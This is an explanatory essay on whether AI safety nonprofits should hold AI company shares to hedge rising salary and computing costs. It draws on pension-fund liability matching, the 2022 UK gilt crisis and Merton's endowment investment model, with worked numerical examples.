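# Holding AI stock to hedge the rising costs of an AI safety organization

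## Why an organization's costs might decide what it invests in

AI safety organizations are mostly small nonprofits that study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and what companies and governments could do to prevent it. They spend much of their money on people who understand the technology, and some also pay for computing power to run experiments. AI companies hire from the same pool of researchers and use the same chips. When those companies prosper, the work a safety organization planned may cost more than it budgeted.

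An organization can invest its reserves in AI equity, meaning shares in companies whose value depends heavily on AI, such as model developers, chipmakers and cloud providers. If the shares rise in the same years that staff and computing become more expensive, the organization can use the gains to cover the higher costs. Holding an asset for this reason is called cost hedging.

AI safety organizations spend modest sums by the AI industry's standards. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the race to build superintelligent AI, projected spending about $8 million in 2026, roughly two-thirds of it on people, and expected to start the year with $10 million in reserves (MIRI, 2025). Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, lists a $600,000 grant labeled "Compute budget" on its *Support Us* page.

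A hypothetical AI safety organization spends $10 million a year: $7 million on payroll, $1 million on computing, and $2 million on rent and everything else. It also has a $20 million endowment, which here means money it invests to pay for its work over several years. If payroll and computing may cost more in the future, should that change what it invests the $20 million in?

### A payment due in ten years

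Pension funds and insurers have long practised asset-liability matching, which means choosing investments whose value rises and falls with the cost of an organization's liabilities, the future payments it owes or, more loosely, plans to make. In the simplest case, the organization holds one bond to cover one fixed payment.

Suppose the organization owes $1 million in ten years. At an interest rate of 4 percent, a government bond that pays $1 million on that date costs about $676,000 today. The organization buys the bond and uses the payout to settle the debt. If interest rates rise to 6 percent the day after the purchase, the bond's market price falls to about $558,000, a loss of 17 percent. The organization can still pay the debt, because the bond will still pay $1 million on the due date. The cost of providing for the debt has also fallen by 17 percent.

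A savings account is the riskier choice, although it looks safer because its statements never show a loss. If the organization put the same $676,000 in an account whose interest rate then fell to 1 percent and stayed there, it would have about $746,000 after ten years, which is $254,000 less than it needs.

How risky an asset is depends on what its owner will need the money for. The economist John Cochrane writes, in a passage reprinted in Econlib's *How Are Stocks Like Bonds?*, that an investor with a ten-year liability and a ten-year inflation-indexed Treasury bond can ignore the quarterly statements. *Portfolios for Long-Term Investors* (Cochrane 2021) extends the idea to houses. House prices swing a lot, but the owner has to live somewhere, and owning protects against any rise in rents.

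### When the volatile asset is the safer one

AI equity has no maturity date and promises no fixed sum, so it can match a cost only if its value tends to rise and fall with that cost. The imaginary organization has set aside $10 million for next year's work and faces two equally likely futures. If AI booms, the work costs $12 million and AI equity gains 40 percent. If AI slows, the work costs $8 million and AI equity loses 40 percent. (Pay seldom falls outright, but the arithmetic is the same if it rises by less than the budget allowed for.)

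| | AI booms | AI slows |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the year's work | $12 million | $8 million |
| $10 million in cash | $10 million: $2 million short | $10 million: $2 million over |
| $5 million in cash, $5 million in AI equity | $12 million: exact | $8 million: exact |

The mixed portfolio covers the bill in both futures, even though its value rises or falls by a fifth. The cash keeps its value but differs from the bill by $2 million either way. The mixed portfolio does worse than cash if costs rise to $12 million in a year when AI shares fall by 40 percent, perhaps because investors have lost patience with AI companies that are still hiring. The portfolio is then worth $8 million and the organization is $4 million short, twice the shortfall it would have had with cash.

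So everything hangs on how closely the two move together, and the standard vocabulary of hedging exists to put numbers on that. Volatility is the size of the typical swing around the average, which in the table is 20 percent a year for the cost and 40 percent for the shares. Correlation runs from −1, for things that always move in opposite directions, through 0, for no linear relation, to 1, for perfect lockstep; the table assumes 1. The hedge ratio is the amount of the hedging asset held per dollar of the cost being hedged, and the ratio that leaves the least uncertainty is

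hedge ratio = correlation × (volatility of the cost ÷ volatility of the asset)

For the table that gives 1 × (20 ÷ 40) = 0.5, or $5 million of shares against a $10 million cost.

Real hedges match the cost being hedged less closely. *Hedging Strategies using Futures* (2025), a set of course slides from Missouri S&T, describes an airline that will need 2 million gallons of jet fuel in a month and hedges with heating-oil futures, contracts that fix today the price of a later delivery. The two prices have a 0.9 correlation, and they typically change by 0.03 per gallon for jet fuel and 0.04 for the futures. The formula gives 0.9 × (0.03 ÷ 0.04) = 0.675, so the airline should cover about 1.35 million of its 2 million gallons, or 32 contracts of 42,000 gallons each.

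Basis risk is the risk that the hedging asset and the hedged cost move apart. It grows quickly as correlation falls, because the best hedge removes a share of the variance (the square of the volatility) equal to the correlation squared. That share falls from 81 percent at a correlation of 0.9 to 9 percent at 0.3. If the organization's costs and AI shares had a correlation of 0.3, the best hedge would be $1.5 million of shares, which would shrink the typical gap between money and bills from $2 million to about $1.91 million, hardly enough to justify the administrative work. A treasurer who trusted the table and held $5 million of shares would widen the typical gap to about $2.37 million. At that correlation, holding more than $3 million of shares would leave the organization less certain of paying its bills than holding cash would.

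Holding AI stock also carries concentration risk, the added risk of depending on one company or sector. If the $5 million is all in one company and its shares halve, the organization loses $2.5 million, enough to fund three months of its work. Such losses do happen. According to *Most donors get risk wrong* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, semiconductor and AI hardware stocks lost more than $1 trillion in July.

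### The argument in premises

The case for cost hedging with AI equity needs all of the following to be true.

1. The organization's costs rise when AI progresses faster than expected.
2. AI equity also gains when AI progresses faster than expected.
3. Costs and shares move together closely enough, and soon enough, that the gains are there when the bills arrive.
4. No other hedge does the job better or more cheaply.
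5. The protection is worth more than the concentration risk that comes with it.

The first two premises are plausible, but the third doesn't follow from them. Suppose that costs and shares each have a correlation of 0.5 with AI progress. The correlation between costs and shares could then be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. It would be 0.25 if the other factors that affect costs were unrelated to the other factors that affect shares. Many other factors affect each of them. Interest rates and news about which company is winning move share prices, and visa rules and the number of new graduates move salaries. Premise 3 therefore needs its own evidence about this cost and these shares.

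"Soon enough" is a separate condition because share prices react to news within minutes, while many employers review pay once a year. An organization's shares could soar and then slump before its contracts become more expensive. The words "than expected" also matter because an organization can budget for a rise in costs that everybody foresees, and if investors foresee the same boom, the share price already reflects it. The economist Robert Merton, who worked out this use of an endowment for universities, likewise writes of hedging "unanticipated changes" in costs in *Optimal Investment Strategies for University Endowment Funds* (1993).

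Premise 4, that AI equity must be a better hedge than the alternatives, including cash, is easy to overlook. An organization that worries about the price of computing can sometimes sign a contract that fixes the price in advance. This doesn't depend on a correlation between an investment and the price of computing, because the contract covers the computing itself. The contract has drawbacks, however. For example, the organization may end up with computing it no longer wants.

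To weigh premise 5, we have to consider an organization's grants as well as its endowment. According to the trade-news outlet TNW, the AI safety field's largest funder draws on a Facebook fortune, and the next tier of money comes from equity in two leading AI labs. An organization that depends on such grants already suffers when AI shares fall, even if it owns none. Similarly, MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) mentions that a slump in cryptocurrency may have reduced giving from donors with crypto wealth.

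### Two other reasons to buy the same shares

People who favour AI equity for safety organizations often have something other than costs in mind.

Mission hedging means holding an asset because it tends to gain value when the problem a funder works on gets worse and each dollar spent on that problem does more good. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran introduced the term to describe foundations investing in companies they object to. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2019) describes the aim as aligning the availability of funds with need. For example, a climate foundation with oil shares would have more to spend in years when oil sells well and emissions climb. The argument for AI is that safety work matters more when AI advances quickly, so its funders should have more money at those times.

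An organization might badly want extra money in an AI boom even if it had no rising costs to hedge, for example because its whole staff had signed ten-year contracts at fixed pay. Higher costs can even be a reason to want money outside the boom, because a dollar buys half as much research when a researcher's pay doubles. A funder who cared only about the total amount of research would rather have its money in years when pay is low. Cost hedging suits an organization that values steadiness, because it would lose more by dismissing half its team than it would gain by expanding it by half.

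The other reason to hold AI stock is a bet that the market undervalues AI companies. In the discussion of a 2026 LessWrong post, *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, the case for very high returns starts from AI companies growing from 4 percent of the world's wealth to 60 percent, which would multiply the share of world wealth held by someone with an average AI investment by fifteen. One commenter objects that part of the 60 percent may belong to new private companies that outsiders can buy only after most of the growth, or never. This bet has nothing to do with payrolls. It would be just as attractive to an investor who employs no AI researchers, and it would pay off just as well if AI shares and researchers' salaries were uncorrelated.

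In practice, a funder may hold AI stock both to hedge its costs and because it expects high returns. The same post argues, tentatively, that philanthropists would do well to spend tens of billions of dollars on computing during a future period of very rapid AI progress. A funder who planned to do so would have that future cost to hedge, besides any returns it hoped for. But different evidence supports each motive. A forecast of high returns doesn't show that the shares' price moves with an organization's payroll, and a hedge can be worth holding even if the shares return no more than the rest of the market.

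### Plans and debts

The ten-year bond worked so well because the payment was a debt. A pension fund also has debts, since it owes its members the pensions they have earned. A nonprofit owes much less. It has to pay rent until its lease ends, salaries through a notice period, and the bill for any computing it has signed for. The rest of its future spending is planned but not owed. Cochrane writes that liability streams are "often a choice rather than a fixed set of payments", and contrasts the salaries of tenured professors, which a university can hardly cut, with new centres and outreach programmes, which it can.

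Safety organizations look more like the outreach programme. MIRI's yearly spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020 and fell to $5.4 million in 2022, after it scaled back. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), from a nonprofit that researches the transition to superintelligent AI, presents donors with two possible budgets for 2026, a baseline of $4.1 million with about 13 staff and an expansion to $5.1 million with about 16. The extra million becomes a cost only if donors provide it, so it is unclear which budget to treat as the liability.

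An organization that can shrink its plans when costs rise already has some protection, so a hedge is worth less to it. The hedge still has some value, because cutting a team loses people who took years to find, and an organization may reasonably treat paying its core staff almost as a debt. The usual reply is that a boom in AI is the worst possible time to cut. That is a claim about how much good money does in a boom, so it is an argument for mission hedging rather than for hedging costs.

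Many organizations also have very little to invest. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, appealed for about $2 million to get through its next year. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025* (2025) gives a target of 12 months of reserves. Suppose the imaginary organization had only six months' spending in reserve, or $5 million, and hedged it at the 0.15 ratio for a correlation of 0.3. It would hold $750,000 of AI equity. A 40 percent gain would bring in $300,000, which would cover eleven days of work. An organization in that position depends far more on its next grant than on its portfolio, and it would probably have to sell the shares to meet payroll before the gain arrived.

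MIRI was closer to that position in late 2025 than it is now. It wanted two years of reserves, or $16 million, and was $6 million short. Its winter fundraiser then brought in $3.4 million, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Together, these roughly tripled its reserves. MIRI now has enough money, for long enough, to have a real choice of investments. It also expects the money to make it more confident about new hires and ambitious plans, so the costs it might want to hedge will depend partly on the size of its reserves.

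## Pension funds that hold shares against wage-linked promises

Salaries are a safety organization's largest cost, and pension funds have long had to invest to meet costs that rise with salaries. A final-salary pension pays a retired worker an income for life based on what she earned just before she left, so the fund owes more when wages rise. Many of these funds hold shares. One argument for doing so is that a growing economy raises both wages and share prices, so the shares would gain value as the fund's obligations grow.

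### Why fixed bonds don't fit

*Valuing and Hedging Defined Benefit Pension Obligations* (Lucas and Zeldes, 2006) gives a typical formula, in which the yearly pension is 2 percent of final pay for each year worked. A 45-year-old who has worked for her employer for ten years and earns $80,000 would receive $16,000 a year from the age of 65 if she left today. If she stays until 65, she will have worked for thirty years, and her pension will be 60 percent of whatever she is earning by then.

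Companies can measure this promise narrowly or broadly. The table shows the yearly pension that each measure counts, ignoring inflation.

| Measure | What it counts | If her pay grows 1% a year | If her pay grows 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accrued benefit obligation | 10 years' work at today's pay | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Projected benefit obligation | 10 years' work at final pay | $19,500 | $28,900 |
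| Broad projected obligation | 30 years' work at final pay | $58,600 | $86,700 |

Of the three obligations, fixed bonds can match only the accrued one, and they can match it exactly because future wages won't change it. If a fund bought enough bonds to pay her $58,600 a year and her pay grew at 3 percent, it would be $28,100 short every year for as long as she lived.

In his 1989 article *Should You Use Stocks to Hedge Your Pension Liability?* the economist Fischer Black suggested that shares had a role. Lucas and Zeldes note that he didn't work out how large that role should be, and they tried to work it out themselves.

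### How many shares the promise justifies

In Lucas and Zeldes's model, the stock market affects pay slowly. Each year after share prices rise, the value of workers' future earnings closes about a tenth of the gap to its usual ratio with the market, and current pay then closes about a third of its own gap to that value. They assume that shares return an average of 5 percent a year after inflation, with a volatility of 18 percent, and that safe bonds return 2 percent. They simulate many careers, calculate how much the value of a worker's pension changes when share prices change, and give the fund enough shares to gain or lose the same amount.

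They applied this to the broad projected obligation for 6,178 workers in one pension plan at Alcoa, an aluminium company.

| Worker | Portion of the hedge in shares |
|---|---|
| Aged 22, newly hired | 86% |
| Aged 42, 12 years' service | 70% |
| Aged 52, 22 years' service | 51% |
| Aged 57, 22 years' service | 33% |
| Aged 62 | 8% |
| Retired, or has left the company | none |

The portion held in shares falls as a worker ages because the stock market has less time to influence her final pay. Once she leaves, her pension is a fixed sum, and the fund should replace the shares it holds for her with bonds.

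For current workers' pensions, hedging would justify holding an average of 57 percent in shares. But Alcoa had far more pensioners and former employees than current workers, who accounted for only about 16 percent of what it owed. Hedging could therefore justify holding at most 9 to 11 percent of the whole fund in shares, but Alcoa held 52 percent. Across 168 large companies, the average plan had 70 percent in risky assets, and plans with more pensioners held only slightly less. Most of these funds must have had other reasons for owning so many shares, such as the hope of higher returns.

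American state and local governments made a similar choice. Lucas and Zeldes (2009), in *How Should Public Pension Plans Invest?*, cite figures showing that these governments' pension plans raised their equity holdings from about 40 percent of assets in the late 1980s to about 70 percent two decades later. They call the right policy "an important but unsettled question".

The Alcoa figures come from a preliminary draft and depend heavily on the assumed link between shares and pay. Doubling the assumed speed at which the value of future earnings follows the market raised the average for current workers from 57 to 74 percent. So the evidence for that link matters more than the exact percentages.

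### Wages and share prices over one year and over forty

Pay growth and stock returns have almost no link over a single year. Lucas and Zeldes chose their model's settings to resemble the historical record, and in 10,000 simulated years the correlation between them was −0.009 over one year, 0.11 over three years and 0.22 over five.

One reason is that changes in investors' willingness to take risks drive most short-term movements in share prices. Ludvigson and colleagues (2014) attribute about 75 percent of the quarterly variation in American stock market wealth to changes in risk aversion that are unrelated to consumption or labour income.

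A link between wages and shares is more plausible over decades, because if the incomes of workers and shareholders kept growing at different rates, one group would eventually receive nearly all of the economy's income. In *Portfolio Choice over the Life-Cycle when the Stock and Labor Markets are Cointegrated*, Benzoni, Collin-Dufresne and Goldstein (2007) tested whether labour income and dividends are "cointegrated", meaning that the ratio between them tends to return to a stable level even if they drift apart for years at a time. They found evidence that it does in American data from 1929 to 2004, but using only the data from after the Second World War, they could not rule out that the ratio drifts without limit.

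The result may be weak because the data cover too short a period. Benzoni and colleagues point out that if the link takes about 20 years to appear, sixty years of data contain only about three independent observations. Their measure of labour income also tracks salaries only loosely. It is a total per head of population that includes government transfers, so it can rise when more people have jobs or benefits, even if nobody's pay does.

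They write the speed of the link as κ. In their main model, share prices have no immediate effect on wages, but after t years wages have completed a fraction 1 − e^(−κt) of their adjustment to a lasting change in share prices. Their baseline κ is 0.15, but the post-war data alone suggest about 0.05.

| Years after a lasting rise in share prices | Caught up if κ = 0.05 | Caught up if κ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
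| 1 | 5% | 14% |
| 5 | 22% | 53% |
| 20 | 63% | 95% |
| 40 | 86% | over 99% |

Because pay catches up with share prices slowly, the link between them helps a young pension plan much more than an organization with a five-year endowment. A 27-year-old's pension starts in 38 years, which gives her pay most of a career to catch up with today's share prices. If an organization spends its endowment evenly over five years, the average dollar is spent after two and a half years. A rise in share prices in the fourth year has only a year to affect its payroll, and by then most of the money has been spent.

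At the five-year correlation of 0.22, the best hedge would shrink the typical gap between the organization's money and its wage bill by only about 2 percent.

Another estimate is similar in scale. Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2019), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, calculate that if the central bank doesn't react, a 20 percent rise in share prices raises the national wage bill by at least 1.7 percent after two years. At least 0.75 percentage points of this come from people working more hours, which leaves very roughly 1 percent for hourly pay. On the imaginary organization's $7 million payroll, 1 percent is $70,000. A 20 percent gain on $350,000 of shares, an investment equal to 5 percent of payroll, would cover that.

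There is also evidence that shares can gain at workers' expense for long periods. Ludvigson and colleagues find that shifts in income between workers and shareholders are nearly permanent and explain more of the stock market's movements over longer periods. Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri (2026), in *A Macroeconomic Perspective on Stock Market Valuation Ratios*, likewise connect the high share prices of recent decades to weak corporate investment and a fall in labour's share of American companies' output. Benzoni and Chyruk (2009), in *Investing over the life cycle with long-run labor income risk*, support the long-run link but acknowledge evidence that the values of future earnings and financial assets move in opposite directions.

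An employer would still gain from its shares in such a period, but it would need the money less because its salaries would be growing slowly. In the reverse case, it would face high salaries while its shares performed poorly.

### The case for bonds

The economist Zvi Bodie argues in *The ABO, the PBO and Pension Investment Policy* (1990) that pension funds should hedge what the employer has guaranteed. He takes this to be the accrued obligation, which bonds match, and says projected pay rises are "not a target to be hedged". He points out that pension funds had shown little interest in inflation-linked bonds, which they would surely want if they thought their promises grew with prices. He does allow a fund with a surplus to put some of its money in shares, under a strategy that moves the fund into bonds if the surplus runs out.

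Black (1980) had earlier made a strong case for bonds in *The Tax Consequences of Long-Run Pension Policy*. Shares in a pension fund lose value in bad times, so the company has to top up the fund when it can least afford to. At least one large company, the British pharmaceutical firm Boots, acted on such advice, moving its pension fund entirely out of shares in 2001 and partly back in 2005.

Lucas and Zeldes agree with Bodie about accrued pensions, but they reply that a company that expects to keep its workers can also expect to owe them more, and may want to prepare for that. Part of a worker's reward for staying and learning the company's ways is a pension collected much later. She has better reason to trust that promise if the company has already set aside money that will grow along with the pension.

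Bodie also rejects the popular belief that shares become safe if held for long enough. In *Wishful Thinking About the Risk of Stocks in the Long Run* (2020), he measures their risk by the price of insurance against earning less than the risk-free interest rate. At 18 percent volatility, the standard option-pricing formula puts that price at about 7 percent of the sum invested for one year of cover and 22 percent for ten. A long-lived fund therefore can't rely on simply waiting for shares to recover. The hedging argument still holds, because it depends on pensions becoming cheaper in the same futures in which shares do badly, not on shares being safe.

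How much stock market risk a pension fund should take also depends on who covers its losses. In some collective funds, younger and future members share the gains and losses of older ones. Although these funds can spread risk over generations, Boelaars and Mehlkopf (2019) find that they should take less stock market risk if wages and shares move together in the long run, because a market slump would then also cut future members' pay. The link between wages and shares therefore makes shares riskier for people who live on wages, even though it makes them more useful to an employer who has to pay wages.

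### A good match that ran out of cash

Many British pension funds had followed the advice to match their promises with bonds, but had done so partly with borrowed money. A fund with too few assets to cover its pensions could hold government bonds (gilts) to match them, then borrow against the gilts to buy shares or other investments that might earn enough to close the gap. This could go wrong even though the match was sound, as the following example shows.

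1. A fund puts up £10 million, borrows £20 million, and buys £30 million of gilts to match £30 million of pension promises.
2. Interest rates jump and the gilts lose 20 percent of their value, which leaves £24 million. The cost of providing the pensions also falls to £24 million, so the fund is no worse off overall.
3. The fund still owes its lenders £20 million. Its own stake has shrunk from £10 million to £4 million, so it now owes five times its stake instead of twice, and the lenders demand more security.
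4. The cheaper pensions don't bring in any cash. If the fund can't raise money elsewhere in time, it has to sell £12 million of gilts, half of what it holds, to bring its debt back to twice its stake.
5. Other funds are selling too. Gilt prices fall further, and the lenders make new demands.

The forced sale also leaves the fund exposed to a fall in interest rates. If rates then fall again, the pensions cost more to provide, and the fund no longer owns the gilts that would have risen in value to offset this.

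On 23 September 2022, the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, and the yield on 30-year gilts rose by more than a percentage point within days. Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament that funds that had borrowed might have had to sell at least £50 billion of long-dated gilts quickly, in a market that had recently traded about £12 billion a day. On 28 September, the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of gilts a day for 13 days, up to £65 billion in total. It had bought £19.3 billion when it stopped on 14 October. The Bank later called for these funds to keep enough in reserve to survive a rise in yields of about 2.5 percentage points.

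### A payroll compared with a pension

Like a pension fund, a safety organization has costs that rise with wages. The distinction between accrued and projected obligations also applies to it. Salaries it has already agreed to pay for the coming year are like accrued pensions, and it can match them with cash or short-dated bonds. Only pay it has yet to negotiate could justify holding shares.

Staff turnover reduces a pension fund's need for shares, because a worker's pension stops growing with wages when she leaves Alcoa. But a safety organization has to replace a departing researcher at the going rate, so turnover exposes it to market pay sooner than a yearly pay review would.

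The lesson of 2022 applies to any organization whose bills can come due before its hedge pays off, and more strongly when the hedge is shares rather than gilts. An organization that borrowed to buy AI equity could face a demand for cash after a bad week, years before any fall in salaries made up for the loss. Even without debt, it would have to sell at a low price if it had kept too little cash for the next few months' pay. Black's warning about top-ups also applies, since a nonprofit with a shortfall has to ask its donors for money, and some of them may own the same shares.

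The high equity figures for young workers depend on a horizon of decades, which a five-year endowment doesn't have. It needs a link between share prices and pay that works within a year or two. The pension research gives little evidence on whether AI offers one, because it compares the pay of a whole country with the whole stock market. AI companies compete directly for the researchers that safety organizations employ, so those researchers' pay could follow AI shares much sooner.

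## Merton's endowment model and the biology institute

A university is in some ways a better comparison for a safety organization than a pension fund is. It hires scarce specialists, relies partly on gifts, and has no obligation to anyone to do most of the spending it plans. In 1991 Merton circulated a model of how a university should invest its endowment, and he published it in 1993. The model is the formal basis for cost hedging. Unlike the pension research, it can include the cost of hiring one kind of specialist and the shares of one industry.

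Merton had the impression that investment managers treated the endowment as if it were a university's only asset. They looked for the highest expected return at a given level of risk, which leads to much the same mix of risky assets for every university. Merton's model also accounts for what a university's work costs and what other income it has, both of which differ between universities.

### Professors and houses

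In the model, a university carries out activities such as teaching and research, each with a unit cost that is net of any income directly from the activity. If a university spends $50,000 a year teaching a student who pays $40,000 in tuition, the unit cost is $10,000. For a student who also receives $15,000 in financial aid, it is $25,000. Unit costs grow at an expected rate, with unpredictable rises and falls around it. The university cares about how much teaching and research it can do, and about money only as a way to pay for them.

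Merton's main example is faculty housing. Universities of similar quality compete for the same professors, so they have to offer a similar standard of living, and he thinks local housing probably explains most of the difference in the cost of doing so. Suppose a university employs 500 professors, and yearly rents in its town rise by $10,000 more than in rival towns. Ignoring tax, it has to pay each professor about $10,000 more, or $5 million a year. If it owned 500 local houses, it would also collect $5 million more in rent. If local rents fell, it would lose rent but could give smaller pay rises.

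This university needs an asset that gains value when its own town becomes expensive compared with others. Property spread across the country would therefore be a poor hedge, even though an investor who looked only at risk and return would rarely put much of a fund into houses in one town. Merton makes a similar argument for oil investments at universities that use a lot of energy, such as those with large laboratories or very cold winters.

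### Income that already behaves like shares

Gifts and grants are also an asset, even though a university can't sell its right to receive them. If alumni give more when the stock market does well, the university already gains and loses with the market. Merton calls this a "shadow" investment. An engineering school whose donors are technology entrepreneurs has a shadow investment in technology companies, so it should hold fewer of their shares in its endowment. Merton admits this may seem paradoxical, since technology is the field the school knows best. If the school expects a donor to give it a large block of one company's shares, it might even do best to sell that company's shares short, so that it profits if they fall. Merton notes that this might offend the donor.

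He suggests a procedure with four steps.

1. Estimate what each source of income would be worth if the university could sell it, and how that value would move with stocks and other traded assets.
2. Add these values to the endowment to find the university's total wealth.
3. Choose the best portfolio for the total wealth.
4. Subtract the shadow investments. The remainder is what the endowment should hold.

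In Merton's example, a university has a $400 million endowment and other income worth $200 million. That other income behaves like $100 million in stocks and $100 million in cash. The best mix for the university's total wealth is 60 percent stocks and 40 percent cash.

| | Stocks | Cash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best portfolio for total wealth | $360 million | $240 million | $600 million |
| Shadow investment through other income | $100 million | $100 million | $200 million |
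| What the endowment should hold | $260 million | $140 million | $400 million |

The endowment should hold $160 million in stocks if the other income behaved entirely like stocks, and $360 million if it behaved entirely like cash.

A shadow investment in stocks means the endowment should hold fewer of them only if the income is more stock-like than the university's target mix. In the table, the extra income makes the university $200 million richer. Because the university wants 60 percent of its wealth in stocks, it wants another $120 million in stocks, but the income supplies only $100 million. Its $400 million endowment should therefore hold $260 million in stocks, compared with $240 million if it had no other income. When the asset is one industry's shares, the income's exposure can easily exceed the target. If an organization wants 5 percent of its wealth in an industry and grants are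 most of its wealth, it already has too much when a tenth of the value of its future grants moves with that industry.

Merton then describes an institute of biology that receives grants from biotech companies and gifts from successful alumni. Because its gifts rise and fall with biotech shares, the institute has a reason to hold little or no biotech stock. But when biotech companies prosper, they also compete for biologists. If the cost of keeping top faculty then rises by considerably more than grants and tuition do, he argues, the institute may do best to put part of its endowment in biotech stock anyway. It would not need this hedge if its income rose as fast as its costs. A safety organization whose donors own AI shares is in much the same position.

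### The two parts of the portfolio

Merton's equation 13 gives the amount of money to invest in each risky asset. In a simplified notation, it is

amount in the asset = A × b + H₁ × h₁ + H₂ × h₂ + …

A × b is the ordinary investment that any investor would make to earn a return. A is the investor's tolerance for risk, and b is larger for assets with high expected returns relative to their risk.

Each H × h hedges the cost of one activity. h depends on how closely the asset moves with that cost, and H depends on how much more the university needs money when the cost rises. Two universities that hire from the same market face the same b and h, but they can have different A and H because their wealth and preferences differ. So two organizations with identical salary risks may need different hedges.

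When H is positive, the university holds more of the assets that gain as its costs rise. This makes the endowment more volatile than it has to be for its expected return, but keeps the amount of teaching and research steadier. When costs fall, the endowment is smaller than it would otherwise be.

For an organization with one cost and one risky asset, equation 13 reduces to a short formula. This special case isn't in Merton's paper. It assumes that volatilities and average growth rates are constant, and that the organization has constant relative risk aversion γ, which means that doubling its wealth divides the value of an extra dollar by 2^γ, however rich it is.

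1. Let W be the organization's total wealth and S the cost of one unit of research. The organization cares about how much research its wealth can buy, which is W/S. The value J that it places on its situation is therefore proportional to (W/S)^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ), or to the logarithm of W/S when γ is 1.
2. Merton defines A as −J_W ÷ J_WW and H as −J_SW ÷ J_WW, where the subscripts stand for derivatives. Differentiating J gives A = W/γ and H = (1 − 1/γ) × W/S.
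3. With a single asset, h = correlation × S × cost volatility ÷ asset volatility.
4. Multiplying H by h cancels S, and dividing by W gives the hedge as a share of total wealth.

hedge share = (1 − 1/γ) × correlation × (cost volatility ÷ asset volatility)

Without the term in γ, this is the ordinary hedge ratio. The organization should hold the full ratio only if γ is extremely high, and half of it at γ = 2. Total wealth includes the value of future grants, so the organization still has to subtract any shadow investment before it buys shares.

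The ordinary investment, as a share of wealth, is the asset's expected return above cash divided by γ times the asset's variance. Suppose AI equity returns 5 percentage points a year more than cash, has a volatility of 40 percent, and has a correlation of 0.3 with a cost whose volatility is 20 percent. At γ = 2, the organization would want about 16 percent of its wealth in AI equity for the return and 7.5 percent as a hedge. At γ = 5, it would want about 6 percent for the return and 12 percent as a hedge. A more cautious organization would therefore hold less AI equity for the return and more as a hedge.

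### Buying research when it is cheap

The hedge share is zero when γ is 1 and negative when γ is lower, so an organization with a γ below 1 should hold less AI equity than it would if its costs did not rise with AI shares.

This happens because a rise in the cost of research changes the value of an extra dollar in two opposite ways. The dollar buys less research, but the organization can also afford less research in total, so each extra piece is more valuable to it. The two effects cancel when γ is 1. When γ is above 1, the second effect is larger, so the organization values extra money more when research is expensive than when it is cheap. The reverse is true when γ is below 1.

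Suppose a researcher is equally likely to cost $400,000 or $200,000 next year. The organization can split $12 million between the two outcomes in advance by choosing investments that pay off in one or the other.

| γ | Money if research is expensive | Money if research is cheap | Researchers if expensive | Researchers if cheap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4.0 million | $8.0 million | 10 | 40 | 25 |
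| 1 | $6.0 million | $6.0 million | 15 | 30 | 22.5 |
| 2 | $7.0 million | $5.0 million | 17.6 | 24.9 | 21.2 |
| 5 | $7.6 million | $4.4 million | 19.1 | 21.9 | 20.5 |
| Extremely high | $8.0 million | $4.0 million | 20 | 20 | 20 |

An organization that insists on a constant team of 20 averages five fewer researchers than one whose γ is 0.5. So even if costs and shares are strongly correlated, a hedge is justified only if the organization cares enough about a steady team size to accept less research on average.

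Hoxby (2014), in *Endowment Management Based on a Positive Model of the University*, gives Merton's university the explicit goal of adding as much as it can to society's knowledge and skills. She emphasizes that building expertise quickly is expensive. For example, a university that doubled its intake of students overnight would have to find housing and faculty for them immediately. She also compares universities to venture capitalists, who may lose their experts to other employers if they run short of income. A team that swung between 10 and 40 researchers would have similar problems, so these costs favour steadiness much as a higher γ does. They matter less to an organization that can move its existing staff to different work, which Hoxby thinks universities can do fairly cheaply.

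Merton works out a complete solution only for logarithmic preferences, which correspond to γ = 1 and therefore lead to no cost hedging. His paper establishes that an organization can have good reason to hedge its costs, but not that most organizations have such a reason.

### The biology institute in numbers

Merton gives no figures for the biology institute, but an example shows how its income and costs combine in the formula. Suppose the institute has a $100 million endowment and expects gifts and grants worth $50 million, for a total wealth of $150 million. The gifts and grants behave like $20 million of biotech stock and $30 million of cash. The institute's γ is 3, and it would put 4 percent of its wealth in biotech stock for the return alone. Volatility is 10 percent for the cost of its research and 30 percent for biotech stock.

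| | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biotech stock wanted for its return | $6 million | $6 million | $6 million |
| Biotech stock wanted to hedge costs | $0 | $10 million | $20 million |
| Shadow investment through gifts and grants | −$20 million | −$20 million | −$20 million |
| Biotech stock for the endowment | −$14 million | −$4 million | $6 million |

If the institute isn't willing to sell short, it should hold no biotech stock in the first two cases. At a correlation of 0.3, it has a cost worth hedging, but its gifts and grants already give it more than enough biotech exposure. It should start buying shares only when the correlation passes 0.42. The answer is just as sensitive to how the gifts and grants behave. If they behaved like $10 million of biotech stock instead of $20 million, the institute should buy $6 million of shares even at a correlation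 of 0.3.

### What Merton left open

Merton didn't investigate which costs are most worth hedging, or whether any traded securities would hedge them. In theory, any nonzero correlation justifies some hedging, but he says the practical value depends on the size of the correlations. He cites Bodie's inflation research, which found that portfolios of ordinary securities often track the prices of particular goods and services poorly. Merton expected banks to fill this gap by offering more custom contracts.

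Merton also considers owning the things an activity requires, such as laboratories and dormitories. Their value is likely to follow the cost of the activity closely, but a university that buys them has less freedom to change its activities later.

Merton simplifies the model by assuming that the university can borrow and sell short freely, can spend its endowment on anything, and has no influence over its costs. The economist George Constantinides questions the assumption about costs in a comment published with Merton's chapter. He says that student aid and visiting faculty have clear outside prices, but most activities don't. He also points out that the model uses the same price for the average unit of an activity and for an additional unit. The two prices can differ a lot for an employer. If new researchers suddenly cost 50 percent more, an organization that isn't hiring may need to raise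 its existing salaries by much less.

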